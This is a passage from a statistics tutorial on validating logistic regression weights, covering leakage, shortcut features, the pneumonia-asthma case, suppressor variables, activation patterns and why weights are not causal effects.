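Before anyone fits the model, the validator works with someone who knows the field to write down the expected sign of each weight and a rough range for its size. For missed payments, a lender might write "positive, odds ratio between 1.5 and 3 per payment", which means a weight between 0.4 and 1.1. Earlier models are a good source of ranges if they used the same units and a similar penalty. If nobody has a view on a feature, the entry should be "unknown", and a large weight of either sign will need an explanation.

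Each expectation should compare two borrowers who differ only in the feature in question. Lenders may know that older borrowers default less often, but part of that difference comes from their having spent longer in their jobs. If the model also includes years in job, the weight on age could be close to zero without anything being wrong.

For each feature, the list also needs the date its value enters the database and the date the model has to make its prediction. The fitted model contains neither date, so the validator has to ask the people who keep the records.

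### Reading the sorted list

Suppose the lender adds four columns from its database to the loan model and refits it. The table lists the features by the size of their standardised weights. All the numbers are invented.

| Feature | Expected weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Calls from the collections team | not on the list | 2.6 |
| Application number | 0 | −0.9 |
| Years in job | −1.2 to −0.3 | −0.7 |
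| Debt | 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Staff checked the applicant's income | below 0 | 0.4 |
| Missed payments | 0.4 to 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Savings | below 0 | 0.1 |

The collections team phones borrowers who have stopped paying, so most of its calls come after the default that the model is supposed to predict. This is called leakage, which means that a feature carries information about the outcome that won't exist when the model is in use. The leak also explains the low weight on missed payments, because the calls already account for most of what missed payments would predict. A quick way to look for leaks is to compute the AUC of each feature on its own. A feature that almost separates the defaulters from everyone else probably records the default itself.

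The application number is an identifier and should be irrelevant. Its weight is negative because the lender numbers applications in order, and the most recent borrowers have had little time to default. Site codes and dates can cause the same problem. A branch code may get a high weight only because that branch reports its defaults faster. Features like these are shortcuts, which predict the outcome in the analyst's data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. A validator should question them even when their weights are small.

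The last two surprising weights have the wrong sign. Staff check the income of applicants who look doubtful, so checked applicants tend to be riskier, even if checking prevents some bad loans. The database stores savings as 999,999 when the applicant doesn't give a figure, so borrowers who withhold it look like the richest.

Hospital records contain similar problems. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, left length of stay and total cost out of their models' inputs because neither is known when a patient arrives. A legitimate input can also have values that were recorded too late. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, wanted to help doctors decide whether to admit a patient, but their database held the most abnormal findings from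 the first 48 hours in hospital, so a blood pressure reading could date from the day after the decision.

The 1997 paper also acknowledges a data leak that could not be found by reading the weights. The analysts who built the logistic regression had screened the candidate features on all 14,199 patients, including the 4,352 in the test set, so the model's test score may be too favourable.

### Tracing a surprise to its cause

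Before explaining an odd sign, a validator should check that the weight is large enough to matter and estimated precisely enough to establish its sign. CS181's *Lecture #6 Case Study* (2023), a teaching exercise with invented numbers, describes a bank model that predicts whether a loan officer will approve an application, using inputs that range from −1 to 1. The weights on debt and loan amount are both unexpectedly positive, and the exercise suggests that correlation with income may be the reason. But the weight on debt is only 0.0001, so going from the lowest debt to the highest raises the log-odds by 0.0002, which is too little to need explaining. The weight on loan amount is 0.2, but resampling the data gives a 95% interval from −0.82 to 0.98, so its sign is uncertain.

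The same model has a fault that the signs of its weights don't show. It includes income only as a square, with a weight of 0.15, so an applicant with the lowest income gets the same boost as one with the highest. The validator therefore has to know how the analyst built each feature as well as its weight.

If the weight is large and precise, the validator should next compare the people in the data with the people the model will score. A lender, for example, knows the outcomes only of applicants it accepted. If it accepted people with a previous default only when they impressed the loan officer in other ways, a previous default can look harmless.

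Treatment can also reverse a weight's sign, because someone who sees the feature may act on it and change the outcome. The database may not record what they did, so it helps to ask the staff who handle the cases.

A validator can find coding errors by tabulating the outcome for each raw value of a feature. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, found that 91% of the pneumonia patients in the 1997 study's data had a heart rate of zero. The database stored zero for any rate that was normal or missing, and contained no rates between 40 and 120. A single weight on this column could easily come out positive, as a doctor would expect because very fast heart rates are dangerous, so checking the weight's sign would not reveal the problem. The model would then give a patient with a dangerously slow rate of 20 almost the same risk as a healthy one.

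A weight can also have an unexpected sign because features are correlated, or because its feature is a suppressor, which cancels noise in another feature. If none of these explanations fits, the weight may reflect a real finding, which should reappear in data from another period or site.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research group in Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. It compared several kinds of model, including a program that produces if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes this program. A typical rule predicts low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level.

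According to Caruana and colleagues, this program also produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the group showed the rule to its doctors. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. A model that used this pattern to guide admissions would recommend sending these patients home, without the care that had kept them alive.

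The explanation is based on the doctors' judgement. Neither Ambrosino and colleagues nor the 1997 paper reports the asthma rule, and how patients were selected could also have contributed to the pattern, because all 14,199 patients in the 1997 data were inpatients. If doctors admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia but sent other mild cases home, the asthmatics in the data were already less ill. Under either explanation, the weight is wrong for deciding whom to admit. Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997 that using such data assumes a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, an assumption that fails for asthmatics.

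The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, but on the 14,199 inpatients its AUC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's 0.843. Caruana and colleagues report a much wider gap on another dataset, with 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. Those figures match the ones in the 2005 paper, where the models were tested on predicting "dire outcomes" (death within 30 days, a severe complication or an emergency admission to intensive care) in a study of 2,287 patients. That paper also gives the AUC for smaller training sets.

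| Patients used for training | Logistic regression | Standard network | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.818 | 0.829 | 0.836 |
| 800 | 0.829 | 0.834 | 0.862 |
| 1,200 | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.866 |
| 1,601 | 0.774 | 0.854 | 0.863 |

Logistic regression performed worse with more training data, which suggests a fault in how the analysts built the model. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the method of choosing features may be the cause. If dire outcomes were as common among the training patients as among the test patients (11.5%), only about 184 training patients had one, fewer than two for each of the final model's 102 features. With 800 training patients, logistic regression trailed the best network by 0.033 and the standard one by 0.005. The best network was also trained to predict extra targets, including length of stay and hospital cost. The well-known comparison of 0.86 with 0.77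 therefore exaggerates how much accuracy the group had to give up by choosing logistic regression.

The group knew several ways to fix the asthma pattern, such as dropping the feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but it rejected the network because it was concerned about patterns that nobody had found. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, pregnant women also receive more aggressive treatment, so the network might predict a low risk for them and recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had a negative weight on asthma too, but an analyst could see it and change it to zero or a positive number. The group decided to go ahead only with models that people could read.

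The group missed some problems even though its model was readable. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reanalysed the data on the 14,199 patients using a model that fits a separate curve to each feature. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. The researchers suspected that both of these groups of patients had received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation.

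Whether these patterns are errors depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive, and asthmatics die less often under that care. The list of expected signs should therefore name the decision the model will support.

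### Message headers in a text classifier

In a text classifier each word is a feature, so there can be tens of thousands of weights, too many to write down an expectation for each. The validator can instead read the twenty or so largest weights of each sign and ask whether a person would use those words to make the decision.

A standard test case is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from 20 online discussion groups of the early 1990s. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a classifier to tell an atheism group's messages from a Christian group's. Many of its predictions depended on words from the message headers. "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. Their classifier, a support vector machine, did not give each word one fixed weight, so they had to estimate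 each word's influence on individual predictions. In a logistic regression, a validator could find such words by sorting the weights.

The researchers then removed the words that had nothing to do with religion and trained a second classifier. They tested both classifiers on held-out messages from the same two groups and on a new collection of web pages about atheism and Christianity.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
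|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained after removing artefacts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier looked better on the held-out messages because they had the same headers as the training messages. It did little better than guessing on the web pages.

The documentation for scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, has a similar example that uses four of the newsgroups and naive Bayes, a method that also adds up one weight per word. The classifier had an F-score of 0.88 on complete messages, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.77 on test messages without headers, signatures and quoted text. It was still 0.77 after retraining on messages without this material, so the drop didn't come from a mismatch between the training and test messages. About 0.11 of the original score came from text that contains little information about the topic.

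Removing the headers still leaves some shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the names of frequent posters remained useful to the classifier, because the same people wrote messages in both the training and test sets. Testing on messages by different people would show how much the score depends on those names.

### Repairing the model and refitting

The right fix depends on the cause. The lender should delete the collections calls and the application number, and recode the missing savings. A treatment effect is harder to fix, because that ideally requires data on similar people who didn't get the treatment. Cooper and colleagues noted in 1997 that randomly assigning pneumonia patients to home or hospital would be unethical, since some very ill patients would end up at home. Observational data may include too few such patients. In the 2005 test set, doctors had treated 280 patients at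 home, and only five of them had a dire outcome.

Deleting a feature often doesn't delete its signal. When the analyst refits the model, the weights on correlated features shift to make up for the loss. In an unpenalised linear regression, each remaining weight changes by exactly

deleted weight × b

where b is that feature's slope in a regression that predicts the deleted feature from all the others. The formula is only approximate for logistic regression. Suppose asthma has a weight of −0.6 and, among otherwise similar patients, asthma is 50 percentage points more common in those who wheeze. Deleting asthma then lowers the weight on wheezing by about 0.3, and the model still underestimates the risk of many asthmatics.

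The pneumonia data from 1997 are an extreme example of this. They include asthma, nine other diseases and a count of how many of the ten each patient has, so subtracting the other nine from the count gives asthma exactly. In an unpenalised logistic regression with all these features, deleting the asthma column wouldn't change any predictions.

The shift can also be useful. Once the lender deletes the collections-call feature, missed payments should regain the weight they lost to it. The shift does harm when the signal itself is wrong for the decision, as with asthma.

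To test whether other features can stand in for the deleted one, the analyst can train a model to predict the deleted feature from those that remain. If this model's AUC is near 0.5, the remaining features can carry little of the signal, at least in a form that model can use. The analyst should also keep the deleted column in the test data to identify patients with asthma, and compare their predicted risk before and after the deletion. If their average predicted risk has hardly risen, other features are standing in for the deleted one.

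Another option is to keep asthma in the model during fitting and then set its weight to zero without refitting. The other weights don't change to compensate, and an asthmatic gets the same score as an otherwise identical patient without asthma. The predictions will no longer add up to the number of deaths in the training data, so the intercept check described earlier will fail. An asthmatic's score may still be too low, because asthma probably raises the risk of a patient at home. The right positive weight can't be estimated from these data, so a doctor would have to propose one and document the reason.

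Analysts can also use a sign constraint, which requires a chosen feature's weight to be, for example, zero or above. The problem stays convex, so the fit remains as reproducible as before. If the unconstrained weight is negative, the best permitted weight is exactly zero, because a positive one would be a second minimum of the full loss, which is impossible when the loss is convex and the unconstrained fit is unique. Constraining asthma alone therefore gives the same model as deleting it and refitting, including any shift to wheezing. Constraining wheezing and chronic lung disease as well would block some of that shift.

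Caruana applies the equivalent constraint to the age curve in the pneumonia model, requiring that predicted risk never fall with age. Without it, predicted risk fell after age 100. Few patients were that old, and the 2015 paper suggests that overfitting may be the cause, so the constraint is a reasonable fix. It wouldn't work well for the lender's savings column, because forcing that weight to be zero or below would remove the odd sign but leave the 999,999s in the data.

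After each change, the analyst refits the model and the validator sorts the weights again, because one large leak can hide another. The score on held-out data may well fall. If those data contain the same leak or shortcut, as the held-out newsgroup messages did, the lower score is no reason to undo the change.

### Do people notice mistakes when they can see the weights?

Inspecting the weights is useful only if people notice what is wrong with them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on a related question, with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. Some saw its weights, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments, and the two versions gave the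 same rounded predictions for nearly all of them.

The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. This worked reasonably well for ordinary apartments. The researchers also made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's estimate was about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than for the same apartment with one bathroom. A person who understood the weights should have been able to see why the estimate was too high.

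In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's weights were better at guessing what it would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights corrected the model's prediction less than those who couldn't. The table shows how this last result changed across experiments.

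| Participants | Design | Correction by people who saw the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller |
| 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Smaller |
| 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Where visible weights reduced the correction, the test statistics imply a modest effect of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. It appeared in three separate groups of participants, so it is probably not due to chance. The effect was less consistent for a milder case, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. In the first two experiments, visible weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's prediction for that apartment.

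Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. They also considered anchoring, because participants in the first two experiments guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price, and those who knew the weights guessed a higher figure for the strange apartment. The effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out that step, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. The warning is better evidence for distraction, because the researchers assigned it at random and it removed most of the difference.

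The study tested members of the public on one model and one kind of decision. Dollars per bathroom are also easier to work with than log-odds, which most people in the survey by Dervovic and colleagues couldn't convert into probabilities. Participants priced one apartment at a time, and nobody asked them whether the model was faulty, a question a validator has in mind from the start. The researchers themselves used the weights to design the strange apartments, because they could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black-box model.

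The experiments' results are more worrying when loan officers or doctors see the weights next to each prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose flagging unusual cases, asking users for their own estimate before they see the model's, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. A validator reviewing individual predictions can also write down an estimate for each case before looking at the model's.

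## Why a weight does not measure how informative or causal a feature is

A feature that has nothing to do with the outcome is useless on its own, but it can get the largest weight in the model when it shares noise with other features. That weight can be exactly right for making predictions. A validator who lists expected weights will probably make the mistake of writing "0" next to such a feature.

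### A useless feature with the larger weight

The standard example comes from brain research, where analysts train a classifier to tell two mental states apart and then read its weights as a map of the brain activity involved. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut the wrong tissue.

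The example has two features and two classes. The first feature averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other. The second averages 0 in both classes and has the same spread in both, so on its own it predicts the class no better than chance. Within each class, the features follow a joint normal distribution with variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30.

For classes like these, the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, so a logistic regression with enough data will find the best weights. They are

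w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance matrix and μ₊ − μ₋ is the difference between the class averages, here (3, 0). The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, which gives

w₁ = 0.15 × 3 / 0.063 = 7.1

w₂ = 0.30 × 3 / 0.063 = 14.3

The second feature has no information about the class, but it gets twice the weight of the first because it cancels some of the first feature's noise. When the second feature is one unit above its average, the first tends to be two units below its class average (−0.30 / 0.15 = −2). Adding twice the second feature to the first therefore cuts the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42. If the classes are equally common, accuracy rises from 93.1% with the first feature alone to 99.0% with both. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

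The factor of two depends on the units. If the analyst standardises the features, the weights become 12.9 and 5.5, so the suppressor's weight is now the smaller of the two, though still far from zero.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example that is easier to picture. A doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patients have eaten breakfast. In this invented population, 15% have diabetes, and the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. How much people eat at breakfast has nothing to do with whether they have diabetes. Working out the log-odds from these assumptions gives

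log-odds of diabetes = −43.7 + 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate

A reading of 130 after a breakfast with 60 units of carbohydrate gives a 0.21 probability of diabetes, because the meal explains much of the reading. The same reading after 20 units gives 0.99. The negative weight on carbohydrate is correct, but anyone who took it as a fact about diet would wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

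Loan data can contain suppressors too. Suppose the lender counts missed payments over a borrower's whole credit history. People with longer histories have had more chances to miss a payment, so history length may get a negative weight even if it is unrelated to default.

### What the model does and what the feature tells us

Even a suppressor's weight correctly describes how the model's score changes when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. In the diabetes model, entering a larger breakfast with the same glucose reading lowers the predicted risk.

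In real patients, a change in one feature may change others. A patient who eats 10 more units of carbohydrate at breakfast will have a glucose reading about 4 points higher. The higher glucose raises the score by 1.6 and the extra carbohydrate lowers it by 1.6, so the prediction doesn't change. The carbohydrate term corrects the score for the effect of breakfast on glucose.

A weight can overstate or understate how much information a feature carries about the outcome on its own. If the second feature in the two-feature example instead averages −0.44 in the first class and 0.44 in the second, its weight is exactly zero, because the first feature already supplies everything it could add. Yet the second feature alone would classify 87% of cases correctly. A weight of zero therefore doesn't show that a feature is unrelated to the outcome, which matters to a lender who wants to know whether a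 model could reconstruct information the lender has deleted.

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) recommends asking both questions of each feature. The table adapts its scheme to a logistic regression.

| Weight | Feature on its own | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Related to the outcome | Informative, though possibly a leak or shortcut |
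| Large | Unrelated | Suppressor, or part of an interaction |
| Near zero | Related | Repeats what other features supply |
| Near zero | Unrelated | Irrelevant to this prediction |

Weichwald and colleagues object to treating the second row as a defect. A feature in that row must influence another feature or share a cause with one, so it is evidence about how the data arose. When a model is validated, somebody should therefore be able to name the feature that a suppressor corrects and explain how the two are connected. This is easy for carbohydrate, but if nobody can do it for another suppressor, that weight needs more investigation.

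### Recovering the activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues propose a correction that uses the covariance matrix. Multiplying it by the weights gives the activation pattern, which describes how each feature varies with the model's score:

a = Σw

For the two-feature example, the entries are

a₁ = 1.02 × 7.14 − 0.30 × 14.29 = 3

a₂ = −0.30 × 7.14 + 0.15 × 14.29 = 0

The pattern is (3, 0), the difference between the class averages, so the suppressor gets zero. The correction works here because the best weights are Σ⁻¹ times that difference, and multiplying by Σ undoes the inverse. Using the covariance across all the data, with the classes mixed together, gives (19.1, 0) instead, which points in the same direction.

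The method applies beyond this example. The score is a weighted sum of the features, so Σw gives the covariance of each feature with the score. Dividing Σw by the variance of the score gives one coefficient per feature. Haufe and colleagues proved that these are the only coefficients that split every feature into a multiple of the score plus noise uncorrelated with the score. An analyst can get the same coefficients by regressing each feature on the score, one at a time. If the features are uncorrelated, Σ has zeros off the diagonal, and each entry of Σw is the feature's weight times its variance.

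The test of the correction used simulated recordings from 64 channels, with 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each. The signal appeared in two areas of the grid. A much stronger distractor, unrelated to the class, overlapped with one of them and also covered a third area. The table shows the correlation between the logistic regression results and the true pattern, where 1 is perfect.

| Penalty | Correlation of the weights with the true pattern |
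|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| L1 | 0.65 |
| L2 | 0.76 |

After the correction, all the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The uncorrected weights were large in the area that contained only the distractor. They stayed large in every repetition, so a significance test would have found that they differed from zero. A small standard error therefore does not rule out this mistake. Neither does an L1 penalty, because the weights it leaves nonzero can still belong to suppressors.

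For ordinary linear regression, the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the outcome, and for logistic regression this is usually a good approximation. A lender could therefore learn nearly the same thing without a model, by comparing the average defaulter with the average repayer. The pattern is more useful for studying the model's score, including scores from classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. If a feature varies strongly with the score but hardly at all with actual defaults, the model is tracking something other than default.

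### When the pattern misleads

A penalty can stop the model from fully cancelling the noise. In linear discriminant analysis, an older method that computes weights directly from the formula above, an L2 penalty adds a constant to each variance before the covariance matrix is inverted. With a constant of 0.15, both weights in the example become 3.4, and the pattern becomes (2.5, −0.5). The suppressor now appears to carry some information about the class. The score is also less accurate, because it contains noise the model could have removed. Haufe and colleagues advise reading a pattern only alongside the model's accuracy on held-out data, since any noise left in the score affects the pattern.

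Covariance also misses some kinds of information. If default risk follows a curve, as in the earlier years-in-job example, the feature can have zero covariance with default and still be useful to a model that fits the curve. Weichwald and colleagues point out that zero correlation generally implies independence only when the variables are jointly normal, which yes-or-no features never are.

A pattern also can't show how informative features are in combination. Suppose an outcome occurs when exactly one of two independent switches is on, and each switch is on half the time. Neither switch alone predicts the outcome, so each has a pattern of zero, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe use this kind of case to argue that examining features one at a time isn't enough. To capture this in a logistic regression, the analyst would have to add the product of the two switches as a feature,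 which would have its own pattern.

The entries of a pattern also depend on the features' units. Debt in percentage points will have a larger entry than debt as a fraction, and a noisy feature with high variance can have a large entry even if it is only weakly related to the score. Dividing each entry by the feature's standard deviation makes the entries comparable, but it lowers the ranking of features that contain the signal along with a lot of noise. In the simulation, correlating each channel with the class recovered the true pattern less well than covariance did (0.87).

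### How often do suppressors get large weights?

A constructed example shows that something can happen, but not how often, and the simulation had a distractor that made up 60% of the data. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, replied that such cases are unusual. They took five minutes of resting activity from electrodes inside one epilepsy patient's skull and kept the 38 channels with clean recordings. They cut the recording into trials, assigned these to two made-up conditions, and added an artificial signal to one condition. They varied the number of channels with the signal from 2 to 38, and the signal's strength from 1 to 8 times the noise.

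The researchers used data with real noise and knew which channels contained the signal. They trained two kinds of classifier and ranked the channels by how much each contributed. Channels without the signal seldom ranked in the top ten, and when they did, the signal was usually weak. Tests that examined one channel at a time also made mistakes, but did so when the signal was strong. The researchers concluded that weights can sometimes indicate where the signal is, but that it is hard to know whether they do in a given dataset.

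This is reasonable evidence that suppressors don't always dominate, but it transfers imperfectly to logistic regression, which the study didn't test. In the two-feature example, doubling the distance between the class averages doubles both weights and leaves their ratio at two, so a strong signal doesn't by itself lower a suppressor's rank. One of the study's classifiers was a support vector machine, whose built-in L2 penalty may explain part of the improvement. The ranking also averaged the weights over about a thousand time points per channel, and the researchers didn't vary how strongly the noise was correlated between channels. When 30 of the 38 channels contain the signal, only eight can be ranked wrongly, but the researchers say that in real recordings of this kind only 2% to 20% of channels usually respond to a given condition.

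A lender or hospital can check its own model, without relying on either study, by comparing each feature's weight with its AUC when used alone. These AUCs also help to find leaks. A large standardised weight and an AUC near 0.5 suggest that the feature is a suppressor, unless it has a curved relation to the outcome or works through an interaction.

After finding a suppressor, the validator should ask whether the features will still share noise when the model is in use. If the second feature in the example stopped tracking the noise in the first, perhaps because someone replaced a sensor, accuracy would fall from 99.0% to 88%. A model without the suppressor would stay at 93.1%.

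### Explanation methods give suppressors credit as well

Many methods for explaining complex models assign an importance score to each feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) proves that most of the popular methods it studies do not separate suppressors from informative features. The proof uses a version of the two-feature problem in which each method's score can be calculated exactly. In this problem, the activation pattern gives the suppressor a score of zero.

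Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs after the analyst shuffles one feature. It attributed importance to the suppressor whenever the noise was correlated, because shuffling the suppressor breaks its link with the noise and makes the model worse.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists other methods with the same property, including LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. For SHAP and other methods based on Shapley values, the result can depend on the version. The paper also applies the point to protected attributes such as sex. A hiring model may have a weight on sex because sex predicts the outcome in the training data, or because another feature varies with sex for irrelevant reasons and the model subtracts that variation. The weight is the same in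 both cases, but in the second, deleting the attribute would leave the irrelevant variation in the score.

Suppressors can also be mistaken for shortcuts. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a watermark on an image could get a high importance score purely as a suppressor, which an analyst could mistake for evidence that the model uses the watermark to identify the class. Checking whether the watermark predicts the class on its own would help distinguish the two.

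*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends activation patterns to models that fit a separate curve to each feature, like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. For other nonlinear models, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) approximates the model near one case with a weighted sum and converts those weights into a local pattern. On image benchmarks where the relevant features are known, this method assigned less importance to irrelevant features than the alternatives did. It needs enough training data near the case it explains.

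Martin and Haufe build a causal diagram into the calculation of Shapley values. Standard Shapley values give carbohydrate a negative role in diabetes, whereas theirs give it no role and count its contribution as part of glucose's importance. The analyst has to supply the right diagram or infer one under strong assumptions.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, a 2021 paper, concludes that examples with suppressor variables refute the widely held view that linear models are easy to interpret. The examples do show that a weight doesn't measure how informative a feature is, but the weight still describes how the model uses that feature. Suppressors are easy to check for in logistic regression, because a validator needs only the weights and a covariance matrix. A deep network can use suppressors too, but it has no single weight per feature to compare with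 the feature's own AUC.

### Why a weight is not a causal effect

Even a feature that is informative on its own may have no effect on the outcome. For example, money trouble can cause both missed payments and default, making them rise and fall together. Such a common cause is called a confounder. If the lender erased a missed payment from a borrower's record, the model would predict a lower risk, but the borrower would be no more likely to repay.

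Some features affect the outcome partly through other features in the model. Suppose that each year in a job lowers the risk of default directly and also reduces missed payments by 0.05. The weight of −0.1 on years in job applies to borrowers with the same number of missed payments, so it leaves out the effect through missed payments. Adding that effect back, using the weight of 0.8 on missed payments, gives roughly −0.1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = −0.14 per year. Missed payments are a mediator, a step between cause and outcome, and including a mediator in the model removes part of the effect from the cause's weight.

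Medical papers often print all the weights or odds ratios from one regression in their second table. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the mistake of reading every row of such a table as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke. In this example, age affects smoking, age and smoking both affect the chance of infection, and all three affect stroke. The study uses one logistic regression with HIV, smoking and age as predictors of stroke.

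If that causal account is right and complete, the weight on HIV is its total effect on the log-odds of stroke, because the model holds both confounders fixed. The weight on smoking is only a direct effect, which leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. The weight on age leaves out any effect that age has through smoking or HIV, since the model holds both fixed.

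Some rows can also be more trustworthy than others. Westreich and Greenland add an unmeasured factor that affects smoking and stroke but not HIV directly. The weight on HIV is still valid, because comparing people who smoke the same amount blocks the route from the unmeasured factor to HIV. The weight on smoking now includes some of that factor's effect. The weight on age is also biased, because age and the unmeasured factor both influence smoking. Among people who smoke the same amount, the two become related even if they are unrelated in the population. The same thing happens with glucose in the diabetes example, where among patients with the same reading, those who ate less are more likely to have diabetes. Martin and Haufe treat suppression as an instance of this effect, which epidemiologists call collider bias.

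Westreich and Greenland suggest either reporting only the weight for the exposure under study or fitting a separate model for each effect. In their first example, estimating the total effect of smoking requires a model without HIV, and estimating the total effect of age requires a model with age alone. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, is stricter and says the weights on the other variables aren't worth reporting.

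That advice is for studies designed to estimate one effect. Someone validating a prediction model needs to check every weight, because each one affects the predictions. But the analyst usually chose the features because they predict well, without asking which ones cause which. So no weight can be assumed to estimate an effect, even the one for the feature that interests the lender most. A lender who wants to know whether payment reminders prevent defaults should send them to a random half of its borrowers.

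The activation pattern doesn't measure the causal effect either, and is sometimes further from it than the weight is. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* discusses a classic example in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients died, so treatment has no association with death. But women were more likely both to get the treatment and to die, and treatment gets a non-zero weight once the regression includes sex. Treatment would therefore look like a suppressor. If sex is the only confounder, though, that weight reflects a real effect that the simple comparison hid.

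### Odds ratios change when an independent predictor is added

A weight in a logistic regression can change when the analyst adds a feature, even without any confounding, mediation or shared noise. Suppose half of the lender's borrowers are salaried and half are self-employed. A previous default is equally common in both groups and multiplies the odds of another default by 5 in each.

| Borrowers | Risk without a previous default | Risk with one | Odds ratio | Difference in risk |
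|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 0.10 | 0.357 | 5 | 0.257 |
| Self-employed | 0.50 | 0.833 | 5 | 0.333 |
| Everyone | 0.30 | 0.595 | 3.43 | 0.295 |

The bottom row averages the risks in the two groups. There, previous default raises the odds from 0.30/0.70 to 0.595/0.405, a ratio of 3.43. A logistic regression gives previous default a weight of 1.61 if it includes the type of employment and 1.23 if it doesn't. Both weights are correct, because the first compares borrowers with the same type of employment and the second compares borrowers in general.

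Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible because the ratio for a whole population needn't be an average of the ratios in its groups, even when the groups are perfectly balanced. The sigmoid is curved, so averaging probabilities and then converting to log-odds gives a different answer from averaging the log-odds. As a result, leaving out a predictor in logistic regression pulls the remaining weights towards zero, even if that predictor is independent of the other features. In linear regression, leaving it out wouldn't change the other weights, as the formula given earlier for deleting a feature correctly predicts.

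The size of the change depends on how common the outcome is and how much the omitted feature matters. If the starting risks were 0.002 and 0.02 instead of 0.10 and 0.50, the odds ratio for both groups combined would be 4.86, close to the 5 in each group. Westreich and Greenland assume a rare outcome in their example to avoid this problem. A hospital that predicts a common complication has to account for the change, which a lender with a low default rate can often ignore.

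A validator who takes expected ranges from an earlier model should therefore check which other features that model included. If a feature's weight was 1.2 in the old model and is 1.6 in the new one, the only reason may be that the new model includes another good predictor. For the same reason, the difference between a feature's weights in models with and without a mediator does not measure only the effect that passes through the mediator.

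Differences in probability don't have this problem. In the table, the difference for everyone, 0.295, is exactly the average of 0.257 and 0.333. The validator can therefore compare two models with different features by using the average marginal effect of previous default in each.

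## Testing whether the weights hold up when the model is refitted

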